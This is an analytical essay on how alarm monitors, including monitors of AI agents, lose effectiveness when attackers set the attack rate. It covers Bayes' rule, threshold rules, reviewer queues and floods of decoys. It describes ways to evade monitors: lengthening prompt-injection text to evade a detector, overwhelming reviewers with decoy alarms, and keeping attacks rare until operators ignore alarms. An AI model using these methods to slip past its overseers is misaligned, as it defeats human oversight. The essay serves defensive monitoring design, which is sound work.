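# How safety monitors fail when attackers control the base rate of attacks

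## Base rates, false alarms and how alarm thresholds are set

A safety monitor examines a stream of events and raises an alarm on those that look harmful. Banks monitor card payments, mail providers monitor incoming messages, companies monitor their network traffic, and AI developers monitor what their models do. Harmful events are usually a tiny share of the stream. This share, called the base rate or prevalence, largely determines how many alarms are real. Operators therefore tune their monitors to an assumed base rate, to a limit on false alarms, or to both. Attackers can undermine either approach because they decide how often to attack.

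### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most monitors give each event a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They make mistakes because harmless and harmful events can get the same score. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes measure from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so a doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some cases and wrongly diagnose some healthy patients.

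At a given threshold, a monitor's detection rate, D, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and its false-positive rate, F, is the share of benign events that raise one. Lowering the threshold increases both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from the theory of electronic signals, plots D against F across all thresholds.

For breast cancer screening, Swets and colleagues give two illustrative points on such a curve. A strict threshold catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women, while a lenient one catches 95% and wrongly flags 50%. If doctors screened 10,000 women, of whom 1% had cancer, moving to the lenient threshold would find 15 more cancers and add 2,970 false alarms. If half of the women had cancer, the same move along the same curve would find 750 more cancers and add 1,500 false alarms.

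An operator therefore cannot choose a threshold from an ROC curve alone. In *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues make this point about intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers and networks for break-ins. Their example is a detector that can detect 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 99.9% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. With 100 attacks and a million benign events a day, the more sensitive setting would catch about one more attack a day and raise 9,000 more false alarms.

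On a normal day, a hypothetical monitor on an online service checks 1,000,000 benign sessions and 100 attacks, a base rate of about 1 in 10,000. Its detection rate is 90%, its false-positive rate is 0.1%, and its reviewers can investigate 1,200 alarms a day. On average, it raises 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are attacks, is 90 out of 1,090, or 8.3%. About eleven in twelve alarms are false, even though the monitor correctly passes 99.9% of benign sessions.

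### Bayes' rule and Axelsson's calculation

Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form. With p for the base rate,

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

The numerator is the share of all events that are attacks and raise an alarm. The denominator is the share of all events that raise an alarm for any reason. Dividing both by (1 − p)F leads to a version in odds:

odds that an alarm is real = p/(1 − p) × D/F.

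An attack is D/F times as likely as a benign event to set off an alarm. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, is 900 for the invented monitor. The odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000 before an alarm, so they are 900 to 10,000 after one, which is again a probability of 8.3%.

People who judge such cases by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, p. This is the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Bar-Hillel (1980). *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

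He then applied the reasoning to computer security. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. That makes 20 intrusive records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Now give the detector a perfect detection rate and a false-positive rate of just 1 in 100,000:

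precision = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 2/3.

Axelsson puts the precision of this almost flawless detector at 66%, so a third of its alarms would be false. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers precision only to about 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, because Axelsson's 100,000 events a day (counting ten records as one event) would then produce 100 false alarms and at most two real ones.

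False positives matter so much because almost every event is benign and could raise a false alarm. Gu and colleagues found the same imbalance using their own measure, the fraction of uncertainty about whether an event is an attack that a detector's output removes. They started from a base rate of 1 in 100,000, with 10% of benign events raising alarms and 10% of attacks going undetected. A tenfold cut in false positives raised the measure from 0.14 to 0.31, while the same cut in misses raised it only to 0.18.

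In the published tests that Axelsson compared, only the best detectors of the time came close to his standard. Several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. No one had yet run experiments on how people respond to false alarms in computer security, so he drew on research from power stations, paper mills and other plants. He concluded that most operators lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. From this he inferred that a security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to investigate them all. His inference concerns the proportion of alarms that are false rather than the total number of alarms.

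Axelsson did not expect the base-rate problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more audit data and he doubted that intrusions would grow at the same pace. Intrusions would have to reach perhaps 30% of activity to change his results, and a site with that many would have a serious problem anyway. He treats the attack rate as a fact about the environment, but attackers who can send attempts with little effort can change it.

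More recent evaluations show the same effect. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were synthetic, one detector alone would have a precision of 57%, while a combination of several would have a precision of only 13%, because the combination's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. The paper advises operators to derive thresholds from their own base rate.

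When attacks are rare, human reviewers have lower precision too. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people looked for deliberate sabotage in records of research assignments. If a flag means rating sabotage at least 50% likely, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 benign ones. If only 1% of assignments contained sabotage, those rates would yield about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones per 10,000 assignments, a precision of 1.6%. This calculation assumes both rates stay fixed, but according to the paper, auditors might behave differently if they expected sabotage to be rare.

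### Four rules for setting a threshold

Operators can choose a threshold using several rules, which require different knowledge. In the table, t is the threshold, N is the number of events per day, and L(s) is the likelihood ratio of a score s, which is the probability that an attack gets that score divided by the probability that a benign event does.

| Rule | Formula | What the operator must supply |
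|---|---|---|
| False-positive budget | lowest t with F(t) ≤ a | the budget a and a sample of benign traffic |
| Alert budget | lowest t with N × [pD(t) + (1 − p)F(t)] ≤ K; in practice, alarm on the K highest scores | the number of alarms K |
| Lowest expected cost | alarm when L(s) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) | the base rate and both costs |
| Target precision | lowest t with D(t)/F(t) ≥ q/(1 − q) × (1 − p)/p | the base rate and the target q |

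A false-positive budget suits operators who know little about the attacks they face. They score a sample of benign traffic and choose the lowest threshold that keeps false positives within the budget, since a lower threshold catches more attacks. This method doesn't use the base rate, so it can't guarantee any level of precision.

The benign sample also has to be large. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out the minimum for monitors that read the internal activations of AI agents. Suppose an operator puts the threshold at the highest score among m independent benign samples. That threshold is too low only if all m samples happened to miss the top fraction a of benign scores, which has a probability of (1 − a)^m. To keep this risk at or below d, the operator needs

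m ≥ log d / log(1 − a).

Keeping false alarms within a 5% budget with 95% confidence requires 59 benign samples. By the same formula, the invented monitor's 0.1% requires 2,995, and Axelsson's 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent benign samples, too few even for a 10% budget, so the procedure did not set a threshold. In the sabotage study, the auditors did not report 90% or higher confidence of sabotage for any of the 49 benign assignments, yet the true rate of such false alarms could still be almost 6%. The guarantee also fails if later traffic differs from the sample.

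An alert budget is based on how much time reviewers have. The operator allows K alarms a day and raises them for the highest-scoring events. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) computed a threshold in advance to limit a detector to an average of one alert per minute. The detector produced 0.64 alerts per minute at that threshold, compared with about 14 and 50 at two looser baseline thresholds.

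Under this rule, whether an event triggers an alarm depends on the other events. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) separates decisions that allocate a fixed number of places from decisions an operator can make independently, and recommends different performance measures for each. With an alert budget of 1,200, the invented monitor's precision on a normal day could not exceed 8.3%, even if all 100 attacks made the list. On a day without attacks, it would still raise 1,200 alarms.

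Timing also matters, because a live system cannot wait for the whole day's scores. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed recorded intrusion data with a rolling cap of ten alerts. Two events from one attack never reached the reviewers, although four of five detectors had agreed on them, because earlier alarms had already filled the cap. A higher cap recovered them. On other data, the ten-alert cap kept both attacks and a five-alert cap lost both. The paper presents the lost attack as a counterexample and makes no claim about how often this happens.

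The expected-cost rule compares ignoring all events with a given score to raising alarms on them. Ignoring them has an expected cost of p times the share of attacks with that score times the cost of a miss. Raising alarms has an expected cost of 1 − p times the share of benign events with that score times the cost of a false alarm. Alarms have the lower expected cost exactly when L(s) exceeds the odds against an attack multiplied by the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the invented monitor should raise an alarm whenever L(s) is above 10,000/500, or 20. An event at that threshold has a 0.2% chance of being an attack. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar case from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

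Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked this out for a detector modelled on one from a 1998 test for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The simulated network had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions in a day. When operators follow the detector's advice, the expected cost per session, in units of one false alarm, is

(1 − p)F + Cp(1 − D),

where C is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. With C at 500, the cheapest of the detector's five settings had a detection rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 15 in 100,000. That means about 31 true alarms and 99 false ones a day, so the best setting leaves three alarms in four false.

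The best setting depends on the base rate. If between 1 in 15 million and 1 in a million sessions were intrusions, the cheapest choice in Ulvila and Gaffney's analysis would be the strictest setting, which catches 60% of intrusions. If intrusions were rarer than that, it would be cheaper to ignore every alarm, and if more than roughly 1 in 140 sessions were intrusions, it would be cheaper to treat every session as one. Elkan proved a formula that converts a probability estimated at one base rate into the correct probability at another, provided that neither attacks nor benign events change in appearance. For example, if a score means a 50% chance of attack when 1% of events are attacks, the same score means about a 1% chance when 1 in 10,000 are.

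Researchers disagree about how far to trust the expected-cost rule. Ulvila and Gaffney argue that judging a detector by its false-alarm rate is a mistake, because that rate leaves out both the damage from misses and the likelihood of attack. Gu and colleagues object that cost figures in security are often subjective because good risk models are lacking. Both points seem right. The expected-cost rule uses more of the relevant information than the budgets do, so errors in that information affect it more. For example, an operator who overestimates the base rate tenfold will set the required likelihood ratio ten times too low.

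Operators who worry about reviewers' trust can instead demand a minimum precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) derives the condition in the table by solving Bayes' rule for the likelihood ratio, D/F, and applies it to tools that predict violent re-offending by defendants awaiting trial. At a base rate of 1%, a precision of 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 99, and a precision of 90% requires 891. The invented monitor, with odds of 10,000 to 1 against an attack, would need a ratio of 10,000 for a precision of 50%, but its ratio is 900. Rescaling its scores would not help, because Pollanen proves that a transformation that keeps events in the same order leaves the available likelihood ratios unchanged. The operator has to find a better score, or raise the threshold and accept more misses.

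A threshold set for high precision can miss most of the cases a detector is meant to catch. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, tested detectors on synthetic transactions, about 0.1% of which were laundering. They set one model's threshold for a precision of 90%. On 1.43 million later transactions, it raised 72 alarms, of which 64 were correct, and missed 1,633 cases, or 96% of the laundering. Flagging the top 1% of scores instead would have caught 13.9% of the laundering but would have raised about 14,000 alarms.

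A precision target is also an average over all alarms, so strong alarms can mask a group of weak ones. The expected-cost rule applies to each alarm separately.

### From rates to workload

A false-positive rate becomes a workload only once the number of decisions is known:

alarms per day = attacks × D + benign events × F.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, converted false-positive rates to daily false alarms for detectors at an industrial test plant. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and 1% produces about 29. The invented monitor has the same 0.1% rate and produces 1,000. Even at the same plant, detectors with the same rate can produce different numbers of false alarms. One of Blakely's detectors gave about one score for every 20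 from the others, so at 0.1% it would raise a false alarm only about once a week.

An operator who measures the false-alarm budget on single steps can instead badly underestimate how many tasks will need review. An AI agent may take many steps to finish a task, and an alarm at any step sends the whole task to a reviewer. If each of n steps has an independent false-positive rate F, a harmless task raises at least one alarm with probability 1 − (1 − F)^n. Gao calculates that a rate of 5% per step becomes 40% per task for ten steps and 64% for twenty.

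Alarms also take time to investigate. Nahimana and Gaba assume 20 minutes per alarm and six productive hours per analyst per day. At a million transactions a day, their model, when set for high precision, would need about three analysts. A conventional set of fixed rules, which caught 31% of the laundering in their test, would raise 106,600 alarms a day, which would take more than 35,000 hours to investigate. On the same assumptions, the invented monitor's 1,090 daily alarms take 363 hours, or about 61 analysts. Its review capacity is 1,200 alarms, so reviewers could handle 110 more.

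## What changes when attackers choose how often to attack

Those 110 spare reviews would cover about 122 extra attacks a day, because one attack in ten raises no alarm. Attackers who send more than that will overload the invented monitor's reviewers, even if they don't disguise their attacks or know how it computes its scores.

### Three quantities that attackers can influence

Evaluations of intrusion detectors traditionally assumed that intruders behave the same way before and after a company installs the detector. In *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) dropped that assumption and named three quantities that intruders partly control. Intruders change the base rate by attacking more or less often. They raise the false-positive rate by crafting traffic that sets off alarms but looks benign to investigators. They lower the detection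 rate by using new attacks that match no known signature or attacks that imitate normal activity.

Attackers can change the base rate just by attacking more or less often, whereas evasion and crafted false alarms usually take some knowledge of the monitor. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied detectors that read the records of AI agents for signs that an attacker's planted instructions have taken over. One detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3% when the researchers lengthened the planted text, although they did not check whether the longer attacks would still have worked.

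Cárdenas and colleagues turned this into a formal model. The operator estimates a base rate, and the intruder may choose any attack rate within set distances above and below that estimate. The intruder can also hide up to a share β of attacks from the detector and make up to a share α of benign events raise alarms. At worst, the detection rate falls from D to D(1 − β) and the false-positive rate rises from F to α + F(1 − α). If the intruder may pick any attack rate from 0 to 1, they call it a chosen-intrusion-rate attack. *Design and Evaluation of Decision Making Algorithms for Information Security*, Cárdenas's 2006 doctoral thesis, examines the simplest form of this attack, in which attackers control only how often they attack and cannot alter what their events look like, so D and F stay at the values the operator measured.

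The model assumes an intruder who knows the ROC curve, the chosen threshold, the estimated base rate and the operator's costs. It also treats all attackers as one intruder. In practice, a single attacker can raise the base rate but can't lower it below the level that other attackers maintain. If 50 people each send two of the invented monitor's 100 daily attacks, one person stopping only reduces the total to 98. Holding back attacks to lower the base rate is therefore realistic mainly where one party is behind nearly all attacks, or nearly all attacks of one kind.

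### A curve of detection rate against precision

When attacks are rare, only a tiny part of an ROC curve is useful. On an ordinary chart, the points where the invented monitor would reach 50% precision are too close to the vertical axis to distinguish from it. Cárdenas and colleagues also doubted that anyone can say offhand whether a false-positive rate of 0.1% is much better than one of 0.5%.

They proposed plotting the detection rate against precision instead, with a separate curve for each base rate, and called the result an intrusion detector operating characteristic. Their example uses a detector from the 1998 DARPA test and base rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Random guessing appears as a vertical line, because its precision equals the base rate whatever its detection rate. The thesis reverses the horizontal axis to show the share of alarms that are false, and renames the chart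 the B-ROC curve. *B-ROC Curves for the Assessment of Classifiers over Imbalanced Data Sets* (Cardenas and Baras, 2006) then presented it to machine learning researchers more broadly.

Each threshold has one point on every curve, and these points are all at the same height because the detection rate does not depend on the base rate. Attackers who change only how often they attack therefore move the monitor's point sideways, which changes its precision. The invented monitor detects 90% of attacks at every base rate, but its precision falls from 90% when 1 event in 100 is an attack to 47% at 1 in 1,000, 8.3% at 1 in 10,000, 0.9% at 1 in 100,000 and 0.09% at 1 in a million.

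Monitors score better on the chart when attacks are common, because each attack that sets off an alarm raises precision. Cárdenas and colleagues note that an intruder worsens a point on the chart most by attacking as rarely as the model allows. If the operator measures expected cost instead, the worst intruder is usually the one who attacks as often as possible, because an attack costs more on average than a benign event. For example, if a miss costs as much as 500 false alarms, the invented monitor's average cost is 0.001 of a false alarm per benign session and 50 false alarms per attack. Neither measure accounts for how many alarms the reviewers can handle.

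### What a change in frequency leaves alone

At a fixed threshold, more attacks of the same kind should change neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026), which studies floods of traffic on industrial networks, found that the precision predicted by Bayes' rule was within 0.1 percentage points of the precision measured on test data resampled to the same attack rate. But resampling reuses the same attacks in different proportions, so this result confirms the arithmetic without showing whether real attackers send the same mixture of attacks when they attack more often.

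Researchers have disagreed about how often the assumption holds. In *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, Webb and Ting (2005) warned against relying on it when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when the measured attributes cause the class. In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) replied that in many real problems the class causes the attributes. An infection causes fever, for example, so an epidemic produces more feverish patients without changing the share of infected people who have a fever. Attacks fit this pattern because they produce the traces that the monitor reads.

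Fawcett and Flach conceded the point about subclasses, however, using the example of mobile phone fraud. Fraudsters and honest customers each fall into several groups with different habits, and both rates can shift if one group grows faster than the others. Attackers who want to send a hundred times as many attacks will probably multiply whichever kind is easiest to produce. Suppose that 80 of the invented monitor's 100 daily attacks are crude and detected 95% of the time, while the other 20 are careful and detected 70% of the time, for an average of 90%. Many more crude attacks would push the average towards 95%, while attackers who sent only a few careful ones would lower it to 70%.

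Real differences between kinds of attack can be much larger. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, fixed the thresholds of three prompt-injection detectors to target a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary prompts. The share of attacks that a detector missed ranged from 1% to 97% across several kinds of attack. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, one detector flagged 77% of successful hijackings but only 22% of failed ones, so if most attacks failed, the detector would raise fewer alarms than the number of attacks suggests.

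Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of those that were harder to tell from attacks. With hijackings at 2% of sessions, its precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the benign mix affects precision as much as the base rate does. That seems right for modest changes in the base rate. The mix changed precision threefold here, whereas cutting the attack rate from 2% to 0.1% lowered precision from 7.6% to 0.4%, and attackers can change their attack rate by far more than that.

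Rates can also drift without attackers planning it. Cárdenas and colleagues used two weeks of the 1998 DARPA data to set a threshold for a simple detector of buffer overflow attacks, which feed a program more input than it has room for. They then applied the threshold to three other weeks, when the base rate was less than half as high. That alone should have lowered the expected cost, but the cost more than doubled. A closer look at one threshold showed that ordinary programs had run with unusually long inputs and that the detector had missed more attacks.

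### The invented monitor at four attack rates

In the table below, the invented monitor's detection rate stays at 90%, its false-positive rate at 0.1% and its benign traffic at 1,000,000 sessions a day. The table assumes that reviewers choose alarms at random when they cannot investigate them all.

| Attacks per day | Alarms per day | Precision | Share of alarms that reviewers investigate | Share of attacks that reach a reviewer | Attacks per day that never reach one |
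|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one in ten days) | 1,000 | 0.009% | 100% | 90% | 0.01 |
| 100 (normal) | 1,090 | 8.3% | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,900 | 47% | 63% | 57% | 432 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 90% | 12% | 10.8% | 8,920 |

At 10,000 attacks a day, the monitor raises 9,000 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Reviewers investigate 1,200 of these 10,000 alarms, or 12%, so an attack's chance of being flagged and reviewed is 90% × 12%, or 10.8%. The daily report would still look excellent, because precision has risen from 8.3% to 90% and reviewers confirm 1,080 attacks instead of 90. But the number of attacks that nobody investigates has risen from 10 to 8,920.

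*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how security teams handle alerts, defines a measure that does reveal the problem. This is the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. For the invented monitor, it rises from zero to 88%.

Better accuracy would hardly help. If the operator eliminated every false alarm, reviewers would still have 9,000 real alarms and time for only 1,200, and the share of attacks they review would rise only from 10.8% to 12%. Cárdenas and colleagues suggest that operators with more false alarms than they can answer give false alarms more weight, which leads to a stricter threshold. That works when false alarms cause the overload, but here nine in ten alarms are real, so a stricter threshold would mostly discard attacks. Attackers could also cause the overload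 with decoys, which need not be harmful.

If attackers instead attack rarely, almost every alarm is false. With one attack every ten days, a real alarm arrives about every eleven days, among some 11,100 alarms. The survey describes a similar ratio at one large security operation, which could link only about 0.01% of its daily alerts, or one in 10,000, to true attacks. Reviewers still have almost as much work, because nearly all of it comes from benign traffic. One of the industrial-network paper's detectors, with a false-positive rate of 0.61% and 340 decisions a second, would produce about two false alerts a second whether attacks made up one event in 100 or one in a million.

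On these figures alone, attackers gain nothing per attack by attacking less often. Each attack still has a 90% chance of raising an alarm, and reviewers still have time to investigate it. Lowering the attack rate helps attackers only if reviewers, thresholds or training data change in response.

When attacks are rare, operators can lower their costs by ignoring the monitor. Suppose a false alarm costs one unit and a missed attack costs 500. On a normal day, the invented monitor costs 6,000 units, with 1,000 from false alarms and 5,000 from ten missed attacks. Switching it off would cost 50,000, because all 100 attacks would be missed. With one attack in ten days, running it costs 1,005 units a day and switching it off costs only 50. Below about 2.2 attacks a day, ignoring every alarm costs less than running the monitor, as with Ulvila and Gaffney's detector. That policy is sound if the base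 rate stays low, but attackers who control the base rate can keep it low until the operator starts ignoring alarms, and then raise it again.

Expected cost is also misleading in the opposite case if the calculation leaves out review capacity. At 10,000 attacks a day, the standard formula includes 1,000 missed attacks and gives an expected cost of 501,000 units. Including every attack that never reaches a reviewer raises it to about 4.5 million.

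Rare misses barely affect some quality measures. One is calibration error, the gap between the attack probabilities that a detector reports and the frequencies that actually occur. Biswas proved that if a detector is confidently wrong about m attacks among N events, those mistakes add at most m/N to an error averaged over all events. Ten such misses among the hypothetical monitor's million sessions would add at most 0.00001, and fewer attacks would add even less. On one set of attacks, a detector had an average error of only 0.06 across all events but 0.91 on the attacks alone. An operator who tracks the average could therefore mistake a monitor that fails on rare attacks for a well-calibrated one.

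Attack frequency also determines how many confirmed attacks an operator can learn from. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system in which investigators check the riskiest transactions each day, call the cardholders and record whether each payment was genuine. Labels for the other payments arrive only days or weeks later, and the system counts any payment that nobody disputes as genuine. Under the same arrangement, the invented monitor would gain 90 confirmed attacks on a normal day, 1,080 on a day with 10,000 attacks, and one every eleven days when attacks are rare. Reviewers would not label the other 8,920 attacks on the busy day, and any that nobody reported would later enter the training data as benign.

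### How the four threshold rules respond

So far, the invented monitor's threshold has stayed fixed. In the next table, the operator reapplies each of the four rules at the new attack rate. The target precision is 50%, and the cost ratio is again 500.

| Rule | 10,000 attacks a day | One attack in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive budget of 0.1% | Threshold stays put; 10,000 alarms compete for 1,200 reviews | Threshold stays put; 1,000 false alarms a day and a real one about every eleven days |
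| Alert budget of 1,200 a day | Threshold rises; every alarm gets a review, but at most 12% of attacks raise one | Threshold falls slightly; at most one alarm in 12,000 is real |
| Lowest expected cost | Required likelihood ratio of a score falls from 20 to 0.2; more alarms | Required likelihood ratio of a score rises from 20 to 20,000; few alarms or none |
| Target precision of 50% | Required D/F falls from 10,000 to 100; more alarms | Required D/F rises from 10,000 to 10 million; room for at most one false alarm in ten days |

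The false-positive budget is the only rule whose threshold doesn't change. Its guarantee holds in both cases, but it covers only benign events and doesn't ensure that anyone has time to investigate the alarms.

An alert budget keeps the workload constant during flooding, but it makes the missed attacks harder to see. The excess attacks never raise an alarm, whereas under a false-positive budget they sit in a queue where a manager can count them. The uninvestigated rate therefore stays at zero and precision could approach 100%, even though the share of attacks that reach a reviewer is still no higher than 12%.

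The expected-cost and target-precision rules use the base rate, and they move the alarm threshold in the opposite direction from the alert budget. They lower it when attacks are frequent, sending more alarms to reviewers who are already at capacity, and raise it when attacks are rare. At a required likelihood ratio of 0.2, the monitor would raise an alarm even on a score that benign sessions produce five times as often as attacks do. This would be sensible if every alarm were reviewed at the same cost. A better cost model would assign a higher cost to each alarm once reviewers run out of time.

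All this assumes the operator knows the new attack rate. An operator who keeps the old estimate won't move the threshold under either rule, so the monitor will behave as it would under a false-positive budget.

### When repeated attempts help the attacker

Attackers often need only one attack to get through. If attempts are independent and the monitor detects each with probability D, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

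1 − D^n.

With a detection rate of 90%, the chance that at least one attack goes undetected is 10% for one attempt, 41% for five, 65% for ten and 90% for 22. With a detection rate of 99%, the attacker would need 230 attempts to reach the same 90% chance. An extra 22 attacks would raise the invented monitor's daily alarms from 1,090 to about 1,110, which is well within the reviewers' capacity.

The formula makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. A monitor with a fixed scoring rule gives identical events identical scores, so an attacker who sends exactly the same attack 22 times gets the same result every time. Repetition helps when the attempts differ in ways that affect the score. The wide range of miss rates in Biswas's tests suggests that trying different kinds of attack may work much better than the formula implies, since an attacker needs only one or two tries with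 a kind that the detector misses 97% of the time.

If the first alarm ends the attacker's access, planning more attempts no longer raises the chance of at least one success. That chance stays at 10%, the probability that the first attempt gets past the monitor, because an attacker who is caught on the first attempt can't make a second. The average number of successes before the first alarm is 0.11, and a plan that needs three successes in a row would work one time in 1,000.

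Collins, in *Payoff Based IDS Evaluation*, models several situations between these extremes. Attacks take place in rounds, each worth a gain P to the attacker, and the defender detects the attacker in any round with probability D. When an attacker is taking over machines, a defender who notices can block the attacker and restore every machine, which wipes out all earlier gains. The expected gain from k rounds is

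kP(1 − D)^k.

Another round raises the attacker's gain only if the number of rounds so far, k, is less than (1 − D)/D, where D is the detection rate. At any detection rate above 50%, the attacker does best to stop after one round. At 5%, the gain peaks at 19 or 20 rounds. Collins applies the same formula to attackers who send files out of a compromised machine and need to stay unnoticed until the transfer finishes.

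An attacker who is only gathering information keeps what earlier rounds revealed, even after the defender blocks further attempts. Since the first round is over before the defender can react, the expected total approaches P/D, which is 1.1 rounds' worth of gain at a detection rate of 90% and 20 rounds' worth at 5%. (Collins's published formula also multiplies the sum by the number of rounds, which would let the gain keep growing without limit after the attacker is blocked.) Attackers have a similar advantage against monitors that examine events only afterwards. For example, Abbasi and colleagues' detectors score a session once it has finished, so an alarm identifies a hijacking but doesn't prevent it.

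Blocking also does little against attackers who can easily replace what they lose. In one of Collins's examples, which uses invented traffic figures, an attacker with 10,000 hijacked computers wants to overwhelm a server that can answer 500 requests a second. The attacker uses 167 computers at a time, each sending three requests a second, and replaces any that the defender blocks. Card fraud is similar. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators immediately block any card on which they find fraud and usually check its other recent payments. Reusing a card is therefore risky, but a fraudster with a thousand stolen cards can move on to the next.

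Flooding a monitor can make repeated attacks worthwhile when they otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose that an account at the invented monitor's service loses access only after a reviewer confirms an attack. On a normal day, each attempt has a 90% chance of ending that access, so the attacker can expect 0.11 successes first. On a day with 10,000 attacks, that chance falls to 10.8%, and the expected number of successes rises to about eight.

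## Flooding the people and systems that investigate alarms

Decoys, which set off alarms but do no harm themselves, use up as much review time as real attacks. They are usually easier to produce, because a decoy only has to look like an attack.

### Review capacity as a queue

Alarms join a queue. Reviewers investigate a fixed number per day, and the rest wait or expire. Let A be the number of ordinary alarms per day, X the number of decoys that raise an alarm, and K the number of reviews. If alarms exceed capacity and reviewers pick at random, then

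chance that reviewers open a given alarm = K / (A + X).

Suppose an attacker sends the invented monitor one real attack and 11,000 decoys on an otherwise normal day, and every decoy raises an alarm. Reviewers face about 12,091 alarms and open 9.9% of them. The real attack's chance of reaching a reviewer falls from 90% to about 9%. Other attackers benefit too, because only about nine of the day's 100 ordinary attacks now reach a reviewer.

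Decoys are easier to notice than a flood of real attacks because they lower the monitor's precision, in this case from 8.3% to about 0.75%, while real attacks raise it. A manager will probably see that something is wrong but won't know from the drop which of the 12,091 alarms matter.

If reviewers keep the unopened alarms, a one-day flood leaves a backlog of about 10,900, which takes 99 days to clear at 110 spare reviews a day. A team that could review 1,500 alarms a day would open only 12% of the alarms that arrive during the flood, but would clear its backlog in 26 days. Extra staff therefore speed up the recovery much more than they help during the flood.

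### Which alarms reviewers open first

Reviewers can also sort the queue. The table shows what happens to a real attack that raises an alarm on the day of the 11,000 decoys. It assumes that each ordinary alarm comes from a different source.

| Order of review | Favourable case for the defender | Favourable case for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.9% chance of review that day | The same |
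| Highest score first | Certain review, if the attack outscores the decoys | No review that day, if 1,200 decoys outscore the attack |
| Oldest first | Review that day, if the attack comes before the flood | A wait of about nine days, if it comes after |
| Newest first | Review that day, if the attack comes after the flood | A wait of more than three months, if it comes before |
| One alarm from each source in turn | Review that day, if the decoys share one source | 9.9% chance, if every decoy has its own source |

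Sorting by score is the most sensitive to the quality of the decoys. Low-scoring decoys have no effect in any number, but 1,200 high-scoring ones hide the attack completely, about a ninth as many as the attacker needed for a 90% chance of escaping random selection. A crude copy of a well-known attack may well score higher than a subtle new one, so a score that works on ordinary traffic can fail against decoys. Sorting by arrival time is also vulnerable, because attackers choose when to attack.

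A budget per source works only if sources are hard to obtain, and on the internet they often aren't. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied network alerts at a US supercomputing centre and found 721,169 outside addresses behind the attack attempts that the centre had blocked automatically. About three quarters of the addresses were active on only one day. One attacker may have used many of them, and a per-address budget would treat each as a separate source.

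Such budgets can also hurt legitimate users. Offices, universities and mobile networks often put many people behind one address. If a service blocks every address that exceeds its budget, one attacker can get everyone who shares that address blocked. Budgets per account avoid this, and accounts are usually harder to get than addresses. But an attacker with stolen accounts can use up their owners' budgets.

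### Informational denial of service

An ordinary denial-of-service attack exhausts a computer with requests. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) proposed the name "informational denial of service" for attacks that exhaust the attention of the people who read alerts, and modeled these attacks mathematically.

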